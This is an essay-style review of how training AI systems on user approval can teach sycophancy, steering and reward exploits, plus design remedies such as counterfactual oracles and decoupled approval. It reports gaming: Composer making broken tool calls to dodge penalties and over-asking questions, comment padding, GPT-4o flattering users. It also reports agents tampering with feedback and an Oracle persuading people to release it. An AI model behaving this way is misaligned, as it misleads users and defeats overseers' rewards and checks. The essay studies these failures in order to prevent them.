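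*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studied people using an assistant rather than choosing between two written responses. In it, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was unmodified. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version's final answer was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the unmodified version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one.

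Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version lowest. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified version, and it also scored lower on respect and trust. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the unmodified one, which was already quite agreeable, so approval seems to level off as agreeableness increases. Training on such ratings might make an accurate assistant more agreeable, but would do little to make an already agreeable one more sycophantic.

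The accurate version may also have lost points for its tone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* provides better evidence because its assistants had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. After trying unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6 percent of 500 people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited its objective advice. People who used the sycophantic assistant in the three-week experiment also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use a sycophantic model again.

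Intending to act on advice is close to accepting a proposal. But a sycophantic assistant mostly supports what the person already thinks, so it may strengthen an existing intention without changing their mind. Naveed and Fain found that people changed their opinion ratings in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions.

Some evidence suggests that people also approve of assistants that take over their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages, and users appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one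 in a thousand conversations.

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Users can give a thumbs up before they come to regret a choice, so training may count that choice as a success.

This evidence fits the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which most people described an assistant with a hidden goal as helpful. It doesn't establish that people like being steered, because many of these users had asked the assistant to decide for them, and people who do so may give more generous ratings anyway.

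### Winning over someone who has no view

Sycophancy and persuasion both depend on the difference between what people approve of and what is good for them. But a system can only agree with someone who already has a view, and the engineer may not have one when the system asks her to choose between the film and the cracks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences don't exist until someone asks for them. They draw on decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or formed one from whatever the question brought to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues expect such effects mainly for unfamiliar, ambiguous or value-laden questions,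 and think people have stable preferences when one option is clearly better.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates how weak such preferences can be. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In some trials, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't report the switch in 91 percent of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Some may have noticed the switch without reporting it. An engineer choosing which subproblem an AI system should work on would surely notice if it started on the wrong one, but she might still have been close to indifferent when she chose.

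Answers from nearly indifferent people can still affect training. Wu trained reward models on preference data in which half the labels had been randomly reversed, so the labels contained no information about quality. The models still tended to give longer responses higher scores. If engineers' answers say little about which subproblem is better, a reward model may similarly base its scores on superficial features of the proposals.

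Suppose the engineer accepts 90 percent of recommendations that match her view and 40 percent of those that go against it, or 55 percent if they are worded persuasively. A system that knows her view then earns the most reward by agreeing with her. If she has no view and would accept either option 60 percent of the time, agreement can't help, but persuasive wording might raise acceptance to 75 percent. The same reward could therefore teach sycophancy on some decisions and persuasion on others.

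People may give up a prior view more easily than this example assumes. In the trial with Claude Code, most analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. A system that works for days can also help form the view it later agrees with. If its progress reports focus on the film, the engineer may favor the film before she reaches the decision point, and the system will then appear to agree with her when it recommends the film.

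Sycophancy and persuasion also have different consequences. A sycophantic system fails to correct the engineer's mistakes, so she makes the choice she would have made anyway. A persuasive system can lead her to make mistakes she would otherwise have avoided.

The size of the preference for agreement therefore doesn't show how strongly people would prefer persuasive answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded only conversations in which the user had made a claim, which would exclude many requests to choose between two options. A developer can't use the 10.6-point gap in HH-RLHF to estimate how often confident wording would persuade an undecided engineer, or take the near-zero gap in Community Alignment as evidence that it wouldn't. A low sycophancy score wouldn't be reassuring either, since the simulated-user experiments produced models that passed such tests while deceiving people.

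A more relevant part of the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. Paid workers without internet access chose between a correct explanation and a convincing defense of each misconception. The workers were not the users who had stated the misconception, so the defense wasn't agreeing with something they had said, though some may have believed it themselves. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the false defense higher 45 percent of the time. Each defense was the one that another reward model had scored highest among 4,096 drafts, so the workers were judging arguments that had been selected for approval and that they couldn't check. The battery engineer's situation is similar, although she knows far more about her subject than the workers did about most of theirs.

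The finding that preferences depend on who is choosing and under what instructions should also apply at decision points. A company therefore can't use public datasets to learn what its own engineers' answers reward. It could find out by randomly varying the wording of proposals while keeping the recommended option and the evidence the same. If the engineers accepted proposals with one wording more often, training on their answers would favor that wording. Sycophancy is easier to test for because a developer can do it without real users, by changing the view in a user's message and checking whether the model's answer changes with it.

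## Products trained on what users accept

Several companies already train models on their users' answers, with far more data than any of these experiments had. One is Cursor, which makes a code editor. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model called Tab predicts the next change. The editor can show this prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the answers for the next round of training.

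### When to stay silent

Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor designed a reward that discourages them. In the simplified version that Jain gives, Tab earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

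The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so the best policy is to show only suggestions above that threshold. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and a penalty of t for rejection. Without a penalty for rejection, the threshold would be zero, and Tab would do best by showing everything. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

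The new model, which became the default in September 2025, made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers doing a similar amount of work would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model seems mainly to have learned when not to suggest anything.

That requires the model to have an internal estimate of how likely users are to accept a suggestion. Jain presumes the model formed such an estimate, although it may cover only whether the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. Even with a good estimate, Tab would have little opportunity to persuade anyone, because its suggestions are only code, with no recommendation or argument.

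When Tab stays silent, the programmer keeps writing, but when the battery system doesn't ask the engineer, it makes the decision itself. A reward like Tab's could therefore teach the battery system to consult her when she is likely to agree and to go ahead alone when she is likely to object.

Hiding suggestions can also make a product look better than it is. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, collected about 169,000 suggestions that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. They trained a separate model to predict acceptance and calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the least promising suggestions. In one version, it would have hidden 53 percent of them, and programmers had rejected 91 percent of those. The acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5 to about 38 percent without any suggestion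 getting better, and programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. (Mozannar and colleagues estimate a larger rise, to 45.6 percent, but their formula undercounts the accepted suggestions that would disappear.)

Acceptance also depends on when a suggestion appears. In an earlier study of 21 programmers, a model given only the code and the suggestion predicted with 62 percent accuracy whether they would accept it. When the model was also given the programmers' own labels for what they had been doing at the time, its accuracy rose to 84 percent. A system that could detect when people were receptive might therefore get more suggestions accepted by changing only their timing.

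### Short suggestions and long comments

In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues explain that the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, so a system can raise its acceptance rate by offering code one line at a time.

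To test this, they took 164 programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution off after every token, producing candidates from one token long to the full solution. A model trained on programmers' past answers then picked the candidate most likely to be accepted. When the model had only the problem description, its picks were spread fairly evenly across all lengths. When it also had the first few lines of the solution, it picked a candidate from the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems, including a single token for at least 40. Every candidate came from a correct solution, so the longer ones contained no extra mistakes.

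Nobody went on to train a model to write code that would score highly, so this is evidence about a reward, not a trained system. The scoring model also learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, many of which may have been short.

GitHub now also measures how many characters programmers accept and keep. Suppose programmers accept 40 percent of 20-character suggestions and 20 percent of 300-character ones, and keep everything they accept. The short suggestions have twice the acceptance rate, but they add an average of only 8 characters per suggestion shown, compared with 60 for the long ones. For its newer model, GitHub reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate and 20 percent more characters accepted and kept.

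An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, made its suggestions longer by padding the code with comments, until GitHub penalized them. GitHub describes the reward for that training in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, not programmers' answers, so models can evidently exploit other kinds of reward too.

A system that asks people to approve plans could benefit from small steps in the same way. If the battery system split a three-week plan into fifteen minor requests, the engineer might approve each one without judging whether the whole plan was worth three weeks.

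### Questions that avoid a penalty

Cursor also has a coding agent, Composer, which edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company trains it on users' responses. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, converts the responses into rewards, updates the model and checks that it hasn't become worse on standard tests. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In the company's A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

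Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, for instance when trying to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and there was no penalty for code it had not written. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good edit, -1 for a bad one and 0 for a question. Asking then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the edit is more likely to be bad than good. The same calculation applies to Tab, but Cursor intended Tab to stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to succeed, whereas it had not intended Composer to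 ask a question whenever an edit was risky.

Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when instructions are unclear. But the reward kept encouraging questions, and Composer would have made far fewer edits if they had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. They describe Composer as recognizing that it wouldn't be punished, though reinforcement alone could produce the same behavior without such reasoning. Users might not have noticed a problem, since each question could seem sensible on its own. Training on people's responses can therefore change when a system consults them, as well as what it tells them.

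Both exploits also point to a possible problem with leaving people's answers out of training. Composer avoided penalties by creating situations that Cursor's reward did not count. If developers leave out only some outcomes, a system may learn to create the situations whose outcomes are left out.

### Hearts and thumbs

Chat products often collect reactions that are weaker evidence of whether the advice worked. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot on Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts during training. Each version answered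 at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes tried to end a conversation for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts, whereas Composer's reward had led it to ask too many.

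Han and colleagues summarize the result as an increase in hearts that maintained helpfulness and safety, but at the higher weight the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so accuracy did little to raise that part of the reward. It also gave some appropriate refusals low scores, since users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Few people leave hearts, but those who did influenced the tone of everyone's replies. The increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128, and was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

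OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 had more serious effects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the changes were made together, it's unclear from this account how much the ratings contributed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update after three days.

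Users' approval also influenced the decision to release it. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but users in an A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI had A/B tested several candidates, and that the one it released stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. This is outer-loop selection, and it could have favored a flattering version even if training had not used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

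OpenAI had trained on users' choices before the April update. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes another Journal report, which found that prerelease versions trained heavily on such preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. This evidence is secondhand, and the tests don't cover everything users value. Training on users' choices might have contributed to the rise in GPT-4o's persuasiveness that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

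### Wording chosen by clicks

Advertising provides the clearest commercial example of training on wording. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, present AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. To build its reward model, Meta paired past ads that had the same image, title and target audience but different text, and treated the text with the higher click rate as preferred. Meta also penalized length during training, because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

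Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in 2024 with 34,849 advertisers. Those with access to it had a click rate 6.7 percent higher than those with a model trained only to imitate good examples. Training on people's responses can therefore make wording more effective outside the laboratory, at least for a choice as minor as whether to click. But the click rate doesn't indicate whether the text became clearer or more misleading. AdLlama is also designed to persuade people, so its success is not evidence that a system with another purpose would learn to persuade.

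Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign that advertisers preferred its text. If so, training on the responses of Facebook users also made advertisers more likely to accept the model's text, although the reward did not depend on whether they used its suggestions.

### How often people approve

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. But when Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Using the 97 percent figure, better wording could raise the approval rate by at most 3 percentage points for permission requests, compared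 with 39 points for plans. If a company trained a model on both kinds of answer, the model would have much more room to learn to persuade users through its plans.

Users may approve a request without checking it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

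Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes training on these answers. A company that trained on them would reward nearly every request, including most of the dangerous ones. It would also reward dangerous requests more often late in a session than early, so a system might learn to delay them until people had stopped reading requests.

### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that these exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment simply gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. The researchers also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model, and that each exploit serves as a bug report developers can use to improve the training.

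This argument is reasonable for Composer's edits. Programmers usually remove code that they discover doesn't work, so good wording is less likely to earn a reward for edits that stay in the code than a reward for immediate approval. But this protection depends on users discovering the problem. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators who could run the programs still approved more of the wrong ones after the model's training. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version. A user who has been persuaded may be satisfied and see nothing to report. Composer's exploits took advantage of the way Cursor converted users' responses into rewards, which users could not see.

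Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before returning to the user. It thinks feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But an engineer choosing between the film and the cracks has no outcome to judge yet. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. These could be more useful to each organization, but training on a small group's answers could also teach a system what persuades that group.

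None of these companies reports that its product learned to deliberately mislead people through framing. They mainly report that training affected when a system makes suggestions, how much it offers at once and how it avoids penalties, and that it made the tone warmer or more flattering. But companies can report only what they notice. Cursor noticed Composer's questions because it monitored how often the agent edited code, and Meta could count the goodbyes. Neither measure would have revealed a model that had learned to leave out a plan's main drawback.

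## Ways to keep people's answers out of training

A company can decide to keep its users' answers out of training, but this can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, a system can still learn to steer people.

### Three meanings of withholding

The weakest way to keep people's answers out of training is to give no reward for the answer itself. The battery system gets no reward or penalty when the engineer accepts or rejects its recommendation, but it earns one point if it then solves the subproblem she chose. This looks safe because the system earns the point for real work.

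Suppose the system solves the film problem 90 percent of the time and the crack problem 60 percent of the time. With balanced wording, engineers choose each one half the time, so the system earns 0.75 points on average. If it words its messages so that 70 percent of engineers choose the film, it earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. The gain is the shift in choices multiplied by the difference in success rates:

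$$\text{gain} = \big(P(\text{film}\mid\text{steering}) - P(\text{film}\mid\text{balanced})\big)\times(0.9-0.6) = 0.2\times 0.3 = 0.06$$

Training therefore still reinforces steering, but more slowly. If 20 percent of messages steered at the start, a pressure of 10 would raise that share to about 31 percent, compared with 65 percent when acceptance itself is rewarded.

The steering can also do harm. Suppose that solving the cracks would recover 10 percent of the battery's lost capacity and solving the film only 4 percent. Balanced wording would then recover 4.8 percent on average and steering 4.3 percent, even though steering earns more reward. The engineer may know that the cracks matter more, but the reward depends only on how many subproblems are solved.

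A stronger version is to leave every conversation that contains a query out of training, so the system is never trained on the message at the decision point. Unlike the judge-model filters in the simulated-user experiments, this rule doesn't require anyone to recognize harmful conversations. But the system may have sent progress reports for days before it asked. If the company trains on those reports and credits them with the project's final result, it reinforces reports that lead the engineer toward the film. Like Composer with its broken tool calls, the system could also learn to ask a question whenever it was about to fail, because the failed conversation would then be left out of training.

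In the strongest version, no later reward depends on the answer. The company could do this in practice runs, where nobody needs the battery. The system writes its message, a coin flip picks the subproblem, and the system works on it. It earns 0.75 on average however it words the message, so the reward doesn't favor any wording. In real projects the engineer still decides, but the company doesn't train on the result.

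The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it picked the film 80 percent of the time, every wording would earn the same 0.84. But the coin does have to be independent of everything the system writes, including the list of options. A system that offered two variants of the film problem, each solvable 90 percent of the time, would earn 0.9 whichever way the coin fell. The company therefore has to draw from a list that the system did not write. Otherwise, the system could steer the choice by leaving options out.

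Choosing by coin flip removes the reward for good influence as well as bad. If the system honestly reported a 90 percent chance of success with the film and 60 percent with the alternative, many engineers would choose the film for that reason. When engineers make the choice, rewarding the system for solved subproblems reinforces both that honest estimate and the loaded phrase.

### Tracing the path from message to reward

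*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general way to check for this problem. The method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points stand for the system's decision and its reward. In the battery example, the message affects the answer, the answer determines the subproblem, and the subproblem affects the chance of success, which determines the reward.

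They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over some variable X if influencing X is a means of getting reward. Formally, for every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \text{observations}]$$

Here U is the total reward, and U with the subscript X_d is the reward if X took the value it would have had under decision d and everything else stayed the same. If the system sends the steering message but the engineer answers as she would have answered a balanced one, the expected reward falls from 0.81 to 0.75. The system therefore has an incentive to control her answer.

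Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. Refusing to reward acceptance removes the direct arrow from the answer to the reward, but leaves the longer path through the subproblem. The coin flip removes that path too, because the engineer's answer no longer determines which subproblem the system works on.

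Their own example is a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. For this to work, the model has to predict what the user would have clicked if earlier posts had not affected them. It might learn this from data on posts offered one at a time.

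This analysis is convenient because it needs no numbers, but Everitt and colleagues note that it cannot compare the strength of two incentives, so it would not distinguish the gain of 0.06 from a gain of 0.2. It also requires the diagram to include every arrow. If the engineer helps decide whether a subproblem counts as solved, and the message has made her enthusiastic about the film, that opens another path to the reward that the coin does not cut. The diagram also shows only the rewards inside training, so it omits any pressure from developers who choose between finished versions.

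### Substituting a default answer

A coin flip uses none of the engineer's knowledge. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a more general method that can use some of it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs may be. Training then rewards only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the developers replace the delicate part with what it would have been if the system had taken some default action.

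Their simplest example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to the world as it is.

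In the battery case, the engineer's answer is the delicate part and a standard, balanced message is the default action. The company would calculate the system's reward from the answer she would have given to the standard message. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate such a value, which here would work as follows:

- The company predicts how she would have responded to the standard message.
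- The company uses a rule about how engineers usually answer, such as an even split, which is the coin flip again.
- The company uses a preference that she stated before the system sent anything.

If the estimate does not depend on anything the system wrote, the system has no incentive to control her answer. A good estimate is hard to get, because reading one message affects how she reads the other. For a single decision, the company could show the standard message to other engineers and use their answers. This is not enough over a long project, because earlier messages will have changed both the work and people's views of it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments alone generally cannot establish these effects over more than one step. Developers would need a simulation or further assumptions.

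A system can also still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. All three estimates slowed the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted a little even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if unrewarded influence is mostly harmless. The researchers call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

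In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) pointed out that a system can systematically influence the delicate part without any incentive to do so, if that part is statistically linked to the reward. A battery system that is better at the film problem will probably have more progress to report on it. An engineer who reads mostly about the film may then choose that problem, and the result looks like deliberate steering. In the discussion under the paper, one reader warned that a fix of this kind leaves much less usable training data and could make a recommender considerably worse.

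### Scoring answers that nobody reads

A different approach is to train only on messages that no person sees. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply it to an "Oracle", an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They were concerned that an extremely capable Oracle might talk people into releasing it, so they assumed that at least one possible answer would persuade them to.

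Their counterfactual Oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's future profit. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden. An automatic system waits for the true value and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time people read the answer and the Oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where o is the answer, F is the true value, and I_E is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. A persuasive answer earns nothing extra, because the Oracle gets its reward only when there is nobody to persuade.

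Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company made 70 percent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. If it had trained on public predictions, it could have reached zero error for that company by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5.

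The battery company could hide the system's recommendation in, say, 5 percent of decisions and choose the subproblem by coin flip. A program would later compare the system's forecast for that subproblem with the result. In the other 95 percent, the engineer would read the forecast, but the company would not train on what followed. At 200 decisions a year, the company would get ten training examples, each of which may take months to score.

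In *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such systems, Armstrong acknowledged another drawback, that users could no longer ask whatever they liked or hold long discussions to clarify terms. The answers also describe a world in which nobody read them. That matters little when predicting a crack in an electrode, which behaves the same whether or not anyone predicted it, but it matters more when predicting a stock price.

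The computer engineer Wei Dai restated the design in terms of ordinary machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). The system learns to match a correct answer, which people or other systems produce without its influence. It keeps learning during use, so it can adapt when conditions change. Whether to train on an episode is decided at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict that choice, its answers in training and in use should not differ noticeably, so good behavior in one is strong evidence of good behavior in the other.

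Dai thought it misleading to call the design safe, because training might produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question, such as doing well on later ones. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the program computing the score is a physical system, which a capable enough Oracle might tamper with. Dai agreed this might happen, but asked whether the risk wasn't much smaller if the answer is only stored in memory and compared with a correct answer produced independently. The risk probably is much smaller for systems like today's, but that doesn't settle Turner's objection for a much more capable one.

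A more practical objection in the same discussion is that several groups might each train an Oracle on the same subject. When one Oracle's answer is hidden, people can still read the others' answers, so the Oracles learn from outcomes that other Oracles have influenced. A company running ten copies of the battery system would have to hide all ten recommendations for a project.

### Restricting what the system can write

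Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth Oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers. If people have checked every answer on the list, the Oracle can't give a dangerous one. People still read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterward, so the system still has an incentive to influence outcomes. The short list limits how it can act on that incentive.

They discuss a case close to the battery decision, in which an Oracle picks the research project most likely to succeed. Funding only its choice and seeing whether it succeeds would leave nothing to compare it with. They suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the Oracle for how much better its own choice does. That doubles the cost of each training example. People's expectations can also still affect the result, since a team may work harder on the project the Oracle recommended.

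The design works best when announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. It also requires the Oracle to be rewarded for one answer at a time. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmful only in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two Oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. If people have checked only that five-bit messages are safe, they don't know whether all 1,024 possible combinations are safe.

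A company could apply the same idea less strictly by presenting all options in a fixed template. Each subproblem gets the same fields, such as estimated time, chance of success, expected gain and main drawback. Software puts the options in random order and sets no default. Where possible, a separate program supplies the numbers instead of the model. The template reduces the shift in choices in the formula for the gain from steering. If the best wording could move only 3 percent of engineers instead of 20 percent, the gain would fall from 0.06 to 0.009.

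A template restricts persuasion much less than it seems to. Five fields with 20 permitted phrases each allow 3.2 million different messages, and training could find the few that persuade best. The AI could also enter an optimistic estimate in the time field. The company can check estimates against results only after the work is finished, and it can't check the estimate for a subproblem that nobody pursued.

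A stricter template also carries less useful information. If the crack simulations crashed, the engineer needs to know, but the template may have no field for that. Adding a comment box solves this problem but lets the system choose its own wording again. One compromise is to allow comments but never train on conversations that include them, although the system might then learn to add a comment when it expects a low reward.

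### Rating one action and taking another

Other designs still train on people's approval but are meant to make it harder to corrupt. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Training updates only the probability of the rated action.

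To see why this can help, suppose the action that the system carried out changes every rating by some amount c. If δ is the true approval of the rated action k in situation s, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is always zero because making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, so the distortion cancels out on average. The equation can separate c from the rest only because the system draws the two actions independently. In ordinary training they are the same action, so the action that distorted the rating also gets the credit for it.

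Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent received its feedback through the distance between two blocks. It could push the blocks, so it could raise its apparent score without collecting any apples.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
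| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval methods in the table used policy gradients and considered only the current step, which removed most of the tampering even without decoupling. Decoupling reduced it further, to the rate of an agent that gained nothing by moving the blocks. The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time.

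The result doesn't carry over to persuasive wording, however. If flattery in one message puts the engineer in a good mood and she rates everything ten points higher that day, decoupling prevents training from rewarding the flattery for that increase. But a loaded phrase mostly raises the rating of the message that contains it, and she has to read that message to rate it. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that they violate the proof's assumption. They suspect that the method might still work if such actions are rare enough, but leave this open. Persuasive phrases are common in human writing, so a language model will probably use them often.

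Decoupling also makes the engineer's job as supervisor harder, because the engineer has to judge proposals that the system will not carry out and so can't see their results.

### Rewarding each step separately

The gain of 0.06 in the battery example arises because reinforcement learning credits an early message for later success. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on its own reward. To keep the system from becoming shortsighted, an overseer also rates how useful each step is likely to be later. In situation s, the policy learns to choose the action a that maximizes

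$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

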